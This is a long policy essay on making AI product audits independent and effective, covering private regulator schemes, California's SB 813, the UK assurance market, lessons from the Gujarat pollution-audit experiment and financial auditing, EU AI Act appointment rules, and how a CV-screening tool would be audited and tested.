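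The government begins by setting the outcome it wants. For self-driving cars, this might be a maximum number of serious accidents per million kilometres. Private organisations then apply for licences to act as regulators by showing that their methods can achieve that outcome. One might inspect the software's code, while another might rely on simulated crashes or on continuous data from cars in use. A carmaker must choose one of these regulators, pay its fees and follow its rules. The government monitors accidents among each regulator's clients, and can suspend or withdraw a regulator's licence if its clients miss the target.

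In Hadfield and Clark's proposal, private regulators design the criteria themselves and compete to find cheaper or more effective ones, whereas an ordinary audit duty fixes the criteria and lets companies choose who applies them. Hadfield and Clark expect this competition to attract investment and talent into oversight methods on a scale that a public agency with a fixed budget and civil-service salaries would struggle to match. A private regulator licensed in several countries could also spare its clients from having to follow different rules in each. England and Wales have a partial precedent in legal services, where a public board oversees several front-line regulators and some firms can choose between them.

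One objection is that companies will choose the most lenient regulator. Hadfield and Clark reply that a lenient regulator would lose its licence, because the government judges regulators by results. This deters leniency only if regulators believe the government would act. The government may hesitate to withdraw the licence of a private regulator that oversees half the industry, because those companies would then have no regulator. The scheme therefore needs enough regulators that clients can move to another if theirs loses its licence, which may be hard to arrange where only a handful of companies build the product.

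Rewarding regulators for catching offenders does not solve the problem either, according to a game-theoretic study by Bova, Di Stefano and Han, *Both Eyes Open* (2023). In their model, AI companies learn to adjust their behaviour to how closely regulators monitor them. If regulators earn a bounty only when they catch unsafe conduct, careful monitoring deters that conduct and so removes the income that paid for the monitoring. The study recommends paying regulators by default and withholding payment when the government finds that they missed unsafe conduct they should have detected. This gives regulators a reason to stay vigilant, but the government must be able to find the missed cases itself.

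That requirement seems to create the model's most serious weakness. The model suits harms that are frequent and easy to count, such as car accidents. For the CV screener, the government would need to know how well rejected applicants would have done the job, which nobody observes. For a rare catastrophe, years without an incident would be weak evidence that a regulator was competent. In such cases the government would have to judge the regulators by their methods. That would take much of the expertise the government lacks, and that lack was the reason for the scheme.

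### California's SB 813

Senator Jerry McNerney introduced a version of this idea in California in 2025 as SB 813. The bill would have the state approve private bodies, later called independent verification organisations, to certify AI models and applications. An applicant would have to submit a plan for auditing AI products and reducing their risks, and the state could withdraw its approval if the organisation lost its independence or its methods became outdated. Unlike Hadfield and Clark's scheme, the bill left certification voluntary and relied on a legal reward to create demand.

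Under a 2025 draft, the reward for certification was protection in lawsuits over personal injury or property damage. A court would presume that the developer of a certified product had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. In the earlier example, if certification lowers the annual chance of having to pay €500,000 from 5% to 1%, it is worth €20,000 a year to the vendor, twice the audit fee. Supporters say this protection gives developers more certainty about what the law requires and rewards those who submit to outside scrutiny.

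The developer saves the €20,000 a year, on average, whether or not certification makes the product safer. Everybody gains if certification prevents four in five injuries, but if it leaves the product unchanged, the saving is compensation that injured people lose. The legal reward therefore attracts careless developers as well as careful ones, and an easy certificate is worth as much to them as a demanding one. A presumption that claimants can rebut does less damage than complete immunity, but rebutting it takes technical evidence that the developer usually holds.

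Wahl (2026), in *What It Will Take to Fix the AI Assurance Market*, reports that the Partnership on AI also has doubts about the bill's exemption from liability. Wahl's employer, Armilla, sells AI insurance and so has a commercial reason to prefer that developers remain liable, but the objection still holds. Liability makes insurance and voluntary audits worth buying, so a legislature that grants protection too easily weakens demand for both in order to strengthen another incentive.

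SB 813 did not become law in 2025. California's two-year legislative session ended on 31 August 2026, and bills that had not passed by then lapsed. If SB 813 was among them, its supporters would need to introduce a new bill. Either way, the Center for Democracy and Technology still counted the bill's central idea, private verification organisations, among current proposals in September 2026.

### Britain's attempt to grow a market without a mandate

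The British government has tried to develop an assurance industry mainly through information, training and research funding. It started from the study that DSIT published in November 2024, which drew on the business survey, interviews with 30 senior business leaders, focus groups with 35 members of the public and an economic analysis by Frontier Economics. Frontier Economics estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in Britain, employed 12,572 people and generated £1.01 billion of gross value added, which is the value of firms' output minus the cost of the goods and services they buy in.

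Most of these firms are not independent auditors. The total consists of 225 AI developers, 182 diversified firms, 84 specialised assurance companies and 33 companies that adopt AI and do assurance in-house. The specialists account for £0.36 billion of the value added. DSIT sorts the industry's products into two main groups, technical tools for assessing AI systems, and services such as consulting and training, so the £1.01 billion covers a good deal besides audits. The UK government acknowledges in its 2025 roadmap that third-party assurers are a relatively small part of the market. The roadmap lists 524 firms in one place and 161 "UK-based assurance firms" in another, without explaining the difference.

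On these figures, Britain has a larger assurance market, relative to the size of its economy, than the United States, Germany or France. An earlier government study found only 17 specialised firms in 2023. British firms earn part of their income from other countries' mandates, so the size of the British market does not show that mandates are unnecessary. DSIT noted that clients took the EU AI Act and New York's bias-audit law into account when they bought assurance. The EU's postponement of its high-risk rules may therefore reduce demand in Britain as well.

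The 2025 roadmap promised a consortium to develop the profession, a framework of the skills that assurers need, a map of the information they require from clients, and an £11 million innovation fund. These measures improve the supply of assurance, but they do not oblige companies to buy it or make it cheaper to buy. DSIT's main demand-side measure in 2024 was an online platform with guidance and a toolkit for smaller companies. This might help companies that are unaware of bias audits, but it does nothing to change the incentives of those that know about them and do not want one.

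Progress has been modest. The consortium started work in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap, and its first-year task is to write a voluntary code of ethics and the skills framework, as techUK reported in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026). The government had planned to open the innovation fund for applications in spring 2026, but when techUK invited the industry to take stock on 28 September, the agenda still included what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications". According to the techUK notice, a year after the roadmap the field still had unclear career paths and lacked an agreed competency framework and a professional body to uphold standards. A new Centre for AI Measurement, led by the National Physical Laboratory, is meant to make different assurers' claims easier to compare.

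Parliament has begun to question the voluntary approach, at least for the most powerful models. In *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists independent verification of safety claims, and liability and redress, among the gaps in British regulation. The government's AI Security Institute still depends on developers' goodwill for access to their models (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026).

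### Why the market forecasts differ so much

Advocates of AI assurance often cite one of three forecasts. Two are British government forecasts for the same industry and year, yet one is almost three times the other. The third is a global figure from the Social Market Foundation's *Assuring growth* (2024), a think-tank briefing by researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

| Forecast | Origin | What it measures | Assumption |
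|---|---|---|---|
| £6.53 billion, UK, 2035 | Frontier Economics, for DSIT (2024) | Value added by firms that supply AI assurance | Growth continues at about the rate of the previous five years, and many barriers remain |
| £18.8 billion, UK, 2035 | UK government roadmap (2025) | Value added, from the same 2024 starting point | Government and industry address the barriers to widespread AI adoption |
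| $276 billion, worldwide, 2030 | Social Market Foundation (2024) | Market for technologies for AI alignment, security, auditing, authentication and risk management | Demand rises quickly; the briefing cites "new modelling" |

The two British forecasts differ only in how fast they assume the industry will grow. It must grow by about 18.5% a year to get from £1.01 billion in 2024 to £6.53 billion in 2035, and by about 30% a year to reach £18.8 billion, nearly three times as much. Frontier Economics based its lower rate on five years of recent experience, a short record for so young an industry. The roadmap gives no calculation for the higher figure.

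Government documents have also changed the conditions and wording of the forecasts. According to Frontier Economics, the market could reach £6.53 billion even if many barriers persist, but the minister's foreword to the DSIT study made the sum depend on government action. The roadmap gives the later forecast as a minimum, "over" £18.8 billion, while the minister's written statement to Parliament, *Roadmap to trusted third-party AI assurance* (2025), gives it as a maximum, "as much as" that amount. DSIT valued Britain's mature cyber-security assurance industry at nearly £4 billion, so the higher forecast would make AI assurance almost five times as large within about a decade.

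The $276 billion is far larger than both, largely because it covers the whole world. Britain produces a little over 3% of global output, and the same share of $276 billion is roughly £7 billion. By 2030, the British industry would reach about £2.8 billion at the slower growth rate and £5 billion at the faster one. Different definitions could explain much of the remaining gap. The global figure includes security and alignment technologies that a developer might build into its own products, and market forecasts usually count sales, which are larger than value added. A firm that sells an audit for €10,000 and spends €3,000 on computing and subcontractors adds €7,000 of value.

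Others who repeat the number tend to omit its broad definition. For example, interface cites $276 billion as the size of the "AI assurance market" while arguing for independent assessors of AI models, who would earn only a fraction of it. The Social Market Foundation's original briefing also did not expect the market to grow unaided. Its recommendations include a three-year plan for introducing mandatory assurance standards and £50 million in prizes and similar payments for technical progress.

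None of the three forecasts separates out independent audits or estimates how much a legal duty to undergo them would add. A rough calculation suggests that the direct effect could be comparatively small. If a law required annual audits of 10,000 products at €10,000 each, auditors would earn €100 million a year. Even with 100,000 products, they would earn only €1 billion. Forecasts in the tens or hundreds of billions must therefore consist mostly of spending on advice, software and security, which companies may buy whether or not the law requires an audit.

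## Deciding who appoints and pays the auditor

A law can require vendors to buy an audit and still let them choose the auditor. An auditor that wants the vendor's business next year then has a reason to be lenient this year. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that in every market they knew of, the audited company hired its auditor directly. If vendors avoid strict auditors, lenient ones will take business from them, even if nobody writes a report they believe to be false.

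### When a lenient report pays

Suppose, with invented figures, that an auditor makes a profit of €4,000 a year from examining a CV-screening tool. This year it finds that the tool is biased against older applicants. If it reports the bias, the vendor will hire another firm next year. If it passes the tool, it will keep the client for five more years and make another €20,000 in profit. If anyone discovers the false report, a fine and the loss of other clients would cost the auditor €50,000. On money alone, the auditor does better by passing the tool if the chance of discovery is below 40%.

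| Arrangement | Gain from leniency | Chance of discovery | Cost if discovered | Expected loss | More profitable report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor chooses, no re-checks | €20,000 | 2% | €50,000 | €1,000 | Lenient, by €19,000 |
| Vendor chooses, one report in five re-checked | €20,000 | 20% | €50,000 | €10,000 | Lenient, by €10,000 |
| The same, with double the penalty | €20,000 | 20% | €100,000 | €20,000 | Neither |
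| Auditor has secure tenure, no re-checks | €0 | 2% | €50,000 | €1,000 | Honest, by €1,000 |
| Auditor has secure tenure, one report in five re-checked | €0 | 20% | €50,000 | €10,000 | Honest, by €10,000 |

Re-checking one report in five is not enough here, because the vendor's future business is worth twice the expected loss. At the original penalty, a regulator would have to re-check more than 40% of reports. Without re-checks, the penalty would have to exceed €1 million, which a small audit firm could not pay. With secure tenure, the vendor cannot end the appointment, so the auditor earns the same €20,000 whatever it reports, and even a small risk of discovery gives it reason to report honestly. The vendor must also have no say in renewing the appointment, or the auditor will again be tempted to report falsely in its final year.

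A vendor can still pay for leniency in other ways. In the earlier CV tool example, the vendor of a bad tool would pay up to €80,000 for a pass. An auditor with secure tenure and a 20% risk of a re-check would need only €10,000 to break even, and the vendor could pay it through a consulting contract. The penalty would have to exceed €400,000 to outweigh an €80,000 payment at that risk. A regime that relies on secure tenure therefore also needs re-checks and limits on what else the auditor may sell to its client.

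### A randomised experiment in Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues tested a change in these incentives with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in India. From 1996, the state required plants with high pollution potential to hire a certified auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the regulator. The safeguards were strict on paper. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify dishonest auditors.

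Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, and auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as 10,000. A proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that were subject to the audit requirement and belonged to the classes served by private audit firms. Most were textile factories. For 2009 and 2010, the researchers randomly placed 233 plants under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules assigned each plant an auditor at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings at the same spots in the plant, without warning and usually within a couple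 of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulate matter in the air, and placed 73% of them just below it, at between 75% and 100% of the limit. Back-checks found that 59% exceeded it. Across all pollutants, back-checks found about 44.3% of readings over the limit, while auditors reported 15.5%. Under the new rules, back-checks found about 38.5% over the limit and auditors reported about 33.1%, so false reports of compliance fell by roughly 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more pollution where the new rules applied, which makes it unlikely that the experiment simply attracted more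 honest auditors.

The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in plants under the new rules. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the fall at 28%. (J-PAL is a research network to which the four economists belong.) Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator's enforcement, which gave plants slightly over the limit little to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

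The estimated fall in pollution is less certain than the improvement in reporting. It depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers cap the most extreme 1% of readings. They argue that those readings were genuine because the plants had a history of violations. The new rules also did nothing about plants that avoided the audit. About three in ten filed no report in a given year under either system.

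Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this change had an effect of its own. But the changes also depend on one another. A central fund achieves little if plants can still choose a lenient auditor, and an auditor whose work is never re-checked can collect the higher fee without taking the measurements.

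Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the gross cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit from lower pollution at $7,300. The regulator approved a permanent version in 2012 and introduced it in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), an organisation that funded the study. Auditors are now randomly assigned to plants and paid a predetermined fee, and academic auditors re-check their work. J-PAL adds that software makes the assignments, so neither auditors nor officials can influence them. Two years is too short to show whether auditing stays honest under such a system, and the researchers warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with the auditors.

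### What carries over to AI

The most useful lesson for AI may be that certifying auditors did not make Gujarat's old system reliable. The system also had compulsory rotation and severe penalties, yet its audits were largely worthless to the regulator. An AI regulator could also watch audit prices. If competent testing of a CV tool costs €6,000 and audits sell for €3,000, auditors are skipping tests.

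In one respect, an AI product is easier to re-check than a plant's emissions. Emissions change from day to day, so two honest inspectors who visit ten days apart will get different readings. A vendor can store an exact copy of its CV tool, though, and a second assessor can run the same CVs through it. If the first auditor invented the results, the discrepancy will be obvious. The regulator would have to ensure that the stored copy is the version customers use, because a vendor could store a better version for the audit, just as Gujarat's plants could run their filters properly only on the day of an announced visit.

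Deciding what to compare the results with is harder. Gujarat had a limit of 150 milligrams of particulate matter per cubic metre, but there is no agreed number at which a difference in rejection rates becomes unfair, and two honest auditors may choose different test applicants or different measures of fairness. A back-check that reaches another conclusion therefore does not prove that the first auditor was lenient. If back-checks expose only half of the lenient reports, the expected loss in the earlier example falls from €10,000 to €5,000. Raising the penalty to compensate would also punish auditors for honest disagreement, and they might then fail every product that is open to doubt.

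Gujarat's formula rewarded auditors for matching the back-check, which works if the back-check is close to the truth. The same formula would reward auditors for guessing the second assessor's opinion if it were applied to a judgement about fairness. A regulator could reasonably pay auditors for accuracy on tests with a prescribed method, and have other auditors review the reasoning behind the rest of the report.

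Random assignment also requires enough auditors who can do the same job. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, and more of them wanted to join the new scheme than it could use. AI products vary more than textile mills, and few firms can assess both recruitment software and software that reads brain scans. Finally, the regulator in Gujarat was already punishing polluters. About one in ten plants in the study had lost their water or electricity at least once in the preceding year. The authorities that enforce the EU's high-risk rules will have no record of punishing violations of those rules when they take effect, so vendors may be slower to react to a bad report.

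### Evidence from financial audits and credit ratings

Financial auditing is closer to AI auditing in this respect, because much of it also depends on judgement. American auditors must tell investors whether a public company's internal controls, the procedures meant to keep its accounts reliable, have serious weaknesses. According to Colorado State University's *Auditors' leniency may be tied to firm growth, research suggests*, a study by Elizabeth Cowle and Stephen Rowe linked reports of such weaknesses, called adverse opinions, to 2.8% lower growth in an audit firm's client list and 4.2% lower audit fees. The effect was stronger when the criticised client was prominent, and firms that later issued fewer adverse opinions recovered some of the lost growth.

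These losses are far milder than in the invented example, where the auditor loses the client after one honest report. Only about 5% of companies change auditors in a given year. But individual partners also face pressure. *When Reporting Internal Control Problems Costs Audit Partners* (Bakke and Rowe, 2026), which used nationwide data on partner assignments, found that partners who issue an adverse opinion are more likely to lose that client to a colleague and tend to end up with less lucrative and less prestigious work. Secure tenure for the audit firm may therefore not be enough if the firm can still replace the partner who wrote the critical report. A regulator could require the firm to justify replacing a partner during the appointment.

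The best-known attempt to make auditors more independent is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed the collapse of the energy company Enron in 2001. Enron had also paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, large consulting fees. The Act restricted the other services that auditors may sell to companies they audit. It gave the choice of auditor to a committee of the company's board, though the company still pays the auditor. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to supervise auditors, with the power to investigate and fine them. Three former chairmen of the American securities regulator, the SEC, testified in favour of making companies change their auditor periodically, but Congress did not adopt this.

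Regulators still had doubts about audit quality under PCAOB supervision. In 2009, the PCAOB was concerned that firms were misapplying a new standard for internal-control audits. Adverse opinions were becoming rarer, and the SEC suspected that auditors were systematically missing or withholding problems, according to *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* In any audit regime, a fall in adverse reports is hard to interpret because either better products or more lenient auditors can cause it.

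Credit rating agencies face a similar conflict, because the company that issues a bond usually pays for its rating. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies from 2011 that found signs of bias. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid one. The gap was wider where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Griffin and Tang compared two teams that worked on ratings of complex bundles of debt at a single agency. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the business-oriented team that assigned them, and the difference predicted later downgrades.

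In 2008, New York's attorney general got the rating agencies to agree to charge upfront. That stops an issuer from withholding the fee after an unfavourable rating, but the issuer can still choose another agency next time. Having investors pay removes that threat. For CV screening, the equivalent would be employers jointly paying for audits. They would want to know whether the tool finds good staff, but they have little reason to pay to check whether it is biased against the people they reject.

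### South Korea's experience with public appointment

South Korea went further than the United States. Under a system introduced in 2019, a listed company chooses its own auditor for six years, then the regulator appoints one for the next three. Kim and Kim, in *Does Periodic Audit Firm Designation Improve Financial Reporting Quality?*, found that the system was associated with better reporting, chiefly less "earnings smoothing", or adjusting accounts so that profits look steadier than they are. An earlier study, *The effects of auditor designation by the regulator on auditor decisions* (2020), concluded that appointment by the regulator may improve audits of companies that try to manage their earnings.

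The reforms made audits more expensive. The average audit fee of a listed company rose from 125 million won in 2017 to 283 million in 2022, according to an industry survey in Asia Business Daily's *"Excessive Corporate Burden"... Auditor Designation System Undergoes Overhaul After 4 Years*. Public appointment did not cause all of the increase, because the same reforms also set standard audit hours and extended the checks on internal controls. But companies complained that they had to pay whatever the appointed firm demanded, a problem Gujarat avoided by fixing the fee.

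Companies also dispute that audits have improved. Researchers often measure audit quality by discretionary accruals, the part of a company's profit that seems to reflect its accounting choices rather than its business. These fell after the reform, but companies argued in *Dimmed Accounting Reform*, another Asia Business Daily article, that this might only mean auditors had stopped accepting unusual but legitimate accounting methods. Regulators will review the system from scratch starting in 2027, according to *주기적 지정감사제 원점 재검토 앞두고…금융위, 저가 수임 감리 착수* (2026), an article in the Korean business newspaper Edaily. It also reports that some studies find no improvement in audit quality despite the sharp rise in fees, and that audit firms may go back to undercutting each other once companies can choose their auditors again.

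Korea has years of data from a large economy and still no agreement on whether public appointment works. The Gujarat experiment produced a clear answer about reporting in two years, partly because it had a random comparison group and partly because back-checks compared auditors' reports with direct measurements. A legislator introducing AI audits could have both from the start by assigning auditors at random to some vendors and re-testing a sample of products under each system.

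### Ways to appoint and pay AI auditors

Appointment and payment are separate choices, and different combinations leave different parts of the conflict in place.

| Design | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Remaining conflict | Main practical difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved list | The vendor | The vendor | Auditors compete to please vendors | Few; it resembles existing practice |
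| Random assignment | A lottery among qualified firms | The vendor, at a fixed fee | Side payments | Needs many comparable auditors |
| Levy-funded pool | Any of the others | All vendors, through a levy | Depends on who chooses | Setting the levy and the fees |
| Public appointment | An authority | The vendor or a public fund | Auditors may try to please the authority | Needs expert and impartial officials |

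Europe usually uses an approved list. Under the AI Act, a provider that needs an outside assessment may generally pick any notified body designated for the task. This lets a vendor find an assessor that understands its product, and competition keeps fees down. But accreditation, which puts an assessor on the list, mostly checks competence, and Gujarat's certified auditors invented readings even though they were presumably competent. An approved list can work only if someone re-checks the reports and removes firms whose reports fail.

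Random assignment is the most direct way to stop auditors from competing for clients by being lenient. For CV screeners, a regulator might draw each vendor's auditor at random from all the firms qualified in recruitment software, excluding any with a conflict of interest, and set the fee by the size of the task. Duflo and colleagues suggest appointments longer than a year where an auditor needs time to learn the client's business, which applies to AI too. A three-year term would spread the work of learning the business over several years while keeping the auditor from getting too close to the vendor. The regulator has to get the fee roughly right, since a low fee encourages auditors to skip tests and a high one wastes money.

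A levy on sales shifts the cost of audits from small vendors to large ones. If 1,000 vendors with combined sales of €2 billion paid 0.5% of their sales, the pool would raise €10 million, enough for 1,000 audits at €10,000 each. A start-up with sales of €200,000 would contribute €1,000, and a company with sales of €20 million would contribute €100,000. This makes a compulsory audit affordable for small firms but does little by itself for auditors' independence. If vendors still choose the auditor, strict auditors lose work just as they do now.

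Public appointment suits products that few auditors are qualified to assess, because an official, unlike a lottery, can match the auditor to the task. Its weakness is that the official may use this discretion to choose an auditor who is unlikely to raise objections, for example if the authority has publicly praised the product or wants to avoid a dispute with a large company. Publishing the reasons for each appointment would help, as would appointing auditors for fixed terms that the authority cannot cut short without cause.

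For common products such as CV screeners, the best evidence supports assigning auditors at random, paying them a fixed fee and back-checking their work. The argument for a levy is that it is fairer to small vendors. Any design seems to need a ban on auditors consulting for the companies they audit, since many British assurance firms already offer to fix the weaknesses they find. A firm could still offer both audits and consulting, but not to the same client, and it could not sell advice to a client soon after auditing it.

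### The AI Office as appointing authority

In July 2026, the European Union introduced a limited form of public appointment. The new Article 75(1e) of the AI Act makes the AI Office, part of the European Commission, responsible for the pre-market assessment of certain high-risk systems. The provider applies to the Commission, which assigns the work to a notified body. That body acts on the Commission's behalf, and the Commission can withdraw the task immediately if the body does it badly.

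The provider pays the notified body directly, but the Commission assigns the work. This reduces the conflict of interest, because a notified body that depends on the Commission for assignments has more reason to satisfy the Commission than to satisfy the provider. However, the provision does not require random selection, fixed fees or back-checks. The provider may also hire the same body for other certification work, which the Commission does not assign.

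Very few systems will go through this procedure. Article 75(1) gives the AI Office exclusive supervision of two groups: systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose AI model, and systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. The first group excludes products under Annex I, such as medical devices, as well as critical infrastructure, the administration of justice and some systems provided by financial institutions, police and border authorities. Article 75(1e) also applies only where Article 43 already requires an outside assessment, which it does for only one of the uses listed in Annex III, biometrics.

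Together, these conditions seem to limit the procedure mainly to biometric systems from companies that develop general-purpose models or run very large platforms. If such a company sold software that recognises faces in a crowd, the Commission would appoint the assessor, at least until the missing technical standards allow the company to assess itself. The AI Office would supervise a CV screener from the same company, but no outside body would assess it before sale. The procedure would matter much more if the Commission used its power to extend outside assessment to other Annex III uses, because the appointment system would already cover CV screeners built on the vendor's own model.

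Article 75a(7) is less conspicuous but may prove more useful. It lets the AI Office appoint independent external experts and auditors to help monitor the systems it supervises. This power applies after sale and is not limited to biometrics. If a company does not comply, the Office can also recover the costs of its supervision from that company. The company would not appoint the auditor or pay it directly, but the AI Office can choose not to use the power.

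### Grading independence

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) argues that the debate so far defines independence too narrowly for AI agents, systems that plan and act with little supervision, because it considers only people and money. Auditors increasingly use AI agents themselves, and an auditor's agent may share the blind spots of the agent it examines. The evidence may also consist of records that the vendor could have altered. The paper therefore grades each audit from 0 to 3 on three scales.

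| Grade | Party: who controls the auditor? | Technical substrate: what do the two systems share? | Evidence: who could have falsified it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | Same model, tools and hosting | The audited agent, which wrote its own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Different model version, but some shared tools, safeguards or hosting | The operator or vendor, which controls the logs |
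| 2 | A separate organisation that the auditee hires and pays | Different model family, vendor and tools | The vendor, but only before it commits to a record that outsiders can verify |
| 3 | A body that someone else appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared AI component, or a fixed check that anyone can repeat | Only someone who compromises the secure hardware or a comparable safeguard |

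The overall grade is the lowest of the three. A regulator-appointed auditor still gets 0 if it uses the auditee's model to read the auditee's own account. If either side conceals which models and tools it uses, the substrate grade cannot exceed 1.

The substrate scale is based on the mathematics of correlated errors. If two reviewers each miss 10% of faults, both will miss the same fault 1% of the time when their mistakes are unrelated, and about 5% of the time when the correlation between their mistakes is 0.44. For *n* reviewers with correlation *ρ*, the number of effectively independent opinions is *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*). Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth about two independent votes, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.44. Those models were judging text rather than auditing products, but the result suggests that buying from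 a different vendor only partly removes the correlation between errors.

Ghanem and Al-Bander's main example is an agent that compares a company's orders, invoices and deliveries. In the first case, an internal audit team checks the agent with another from the same model family, using ordinary logs. This audit scores 1 for party, 0 for substrate and 1 for evidence, so 0 overall. In the second case, an outside firm uses a different vendor's model, a fixed matching rule and records that outsiders can verify. This audit scores 2, 3 and 3, so 2 overall. In their mathematical model, the internal audit catches and reports 5.9% of the missed faults in two of four categories and none in the others, while the outside firm catches and reports at least 77% in every category. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that these percentages follow from values they chose.

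One of those values matters a great deal in deciding who appoints and pays the auditor. The model assumes that a firm hired by the auditee reports 90% of the faults it finds, and that one appointed by a regulator reports all of them. Changing the appointment therefore raises the outside firm's result only from 77% to 86%, and Ghanem and Al-Bander rank it below better evidence or a different substrate. In Gujarat, auditors hired by the plants reported only about 35 readings over the limit for every 100 that back-checks found, compared with about 86 under the new rules. With those rates in the model, the reform would raise the result from about 30% to 74%. The comparison is rough, since many of Gujarat's auditors had not looked for the faults at all, but it suggests that the model greatly understates how much changing the appointment can achieve.

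The party scale also needs adjusting for European law. Ghanem and Al-Bander place notified bodies in grade 3, but a body that the provider chooses and pays fits their description of grade 2. A body that the Commission appoints and the provider pays, as under Article 75(1e), falls between grades 2 and 3. A legislator could avoid such arguments by requiring every audit report to state separately who chose the auditor, who paid, and what other business the auditor and provider do together.

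The party scale probably matters most for a simple CV screener that scores applications for a human recruiter. Ghanem and Al-Bander think this kind of tool needs only a conventional audit, and a human auditor who repeats the tests shares no AI components with it. The other two scales become important as vendors sell agents that reject applicants on their own and auditors use AI to examine thousands of decisions. Even a perfect score would not show that the auditor had asked the right questions or tested for the right kinds of harm.

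## Carrying out the audit: access, criteria and tests

An independent auditor can still miss a fault by examining the wrong evidence. The audit of a CV screener described below is hypothetical, since European law does not require independent audits of recruitment software. It assumes that the auditor has the powers set out in the European Commission's *Annex VII* for a notified body under the AI Act's outside assessment procedure, and that the criteria are the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

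### From scope to report

The auditor first establishes what the tool is for. In the vendor's documentation, the tool ranks applicants for entry-level shop work. The auditor compares this with sales material, customers' contracts and the settings employers use, and finds that two customers also use it to rank applicants for management posts, which the documentation doesn't mention. The vendor must either stop that use or have it audited too.

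The auditor next examines risk management, then data, technical documentation and logs, following the order in the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide* (2025). The vendor's risk file should record what could go wrong, how serious the vendor thought each risk was and how it responded, and an audit that checks only that the file exists is weak. For a CV screener, the auditor would expect entries on graduation dates (which reveal age), career breaks and foreign qualifications, each with a test and a result. If every entry dates from the week before the audit and would fit any software, the vendor probably wrote the file for the auditor.

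The data records show what the tool learned from. If the vendor trained it on past hiring decisions, it learned to imitate them, including any prejudice. The auditor needs to know where the CVs came from, who labelled them and how many came from each group. It should also read a sample, because a summary of the data is not enough to properly pass the tool on this step. Annex VII gives a notified body full access to the training and test data where its task requires this. But the records may be poor. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) reports that developers often regard such documentation as time-consuming and optional.

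To check for bias by ethnicity or disability, someone must know which applicants belong to which group, and EU privacy law restricts the use of such data. The AI Act let providers of high-risk systems use these data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. In 2026, the European Union extended this permission to deployers, which include employers. The preamble to the change does not mention auditors, so an auditor may have to supervise the comparison while the vendor or employer runs it.

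To audit quality management, the auditor picks one real change, such as a past retraining of the model, and follows it from the first request through testing and approval to release, interviewing the staff involved. This shows whether they follow the vendor's procedures, which a list of its policies would not.

The auditor then repeats some of the vendor's tests and adds its own. Under Annex VII, a notified body can demand further tests, and if it is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself. A report that gives only overall accuracy is a warning sign, and so is a set of test CVs that the vendor selected.

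Auditors can easily overestimate human oversight if they check only that the software has an override button. A recruiter may be free to override the ranking, but one who opens only the top 20 of 400 CVs won't see a good applicant ranked 250th. The auditor should watch recruiters at work, count overrides in the logs, and plant some obviously wrong scores to see whether anyone notices.

The plan for monitoring the tool after sale should name the person responsible, the figures that person will collect from customers, and the result that would make the vendor withdraw the tool. Without a threshold for action, the plan commits the vendor to very little. The auditor also reads past complaints and checks what the vendor did about them.

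Finally, the auditor reports whether the tool meets each requirement, fails it or can't be judged on the available evidence. A notified body that refuses a certificate must give detailed reasons, and if the training data caused the refusal, the provider must retrain the system before applying again. The report should identify the exact version examined and state what the auditor could not see, so that readers can judge how far to rely on a verdict of "compliant".

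### How many tests are enough

In one test, the auditor takes 300 real CVs, changes only the details that reveal age, and finds that the tool's decision never changes. If the tool fails this test for a proportion *p* of CVs, the chance of *n* clean results in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, which is therefore the upper limit of the failure rate at 95% confidence. For 300 CVs the limit is about 1%, so the clean result does not safely rule out a 1% failure rate.

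If the tool scores two million applicants a year, a 1% failure rate means 20,000 wrong decisions. Lowering the upper limit on the failure rate to 0.1% takes 3,000 tests with no failures. A single failure in 300 tests raises the limit to about 1.6%. The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Thirty variations on each of ten CVs provide much less evidence than 300 different CVs.

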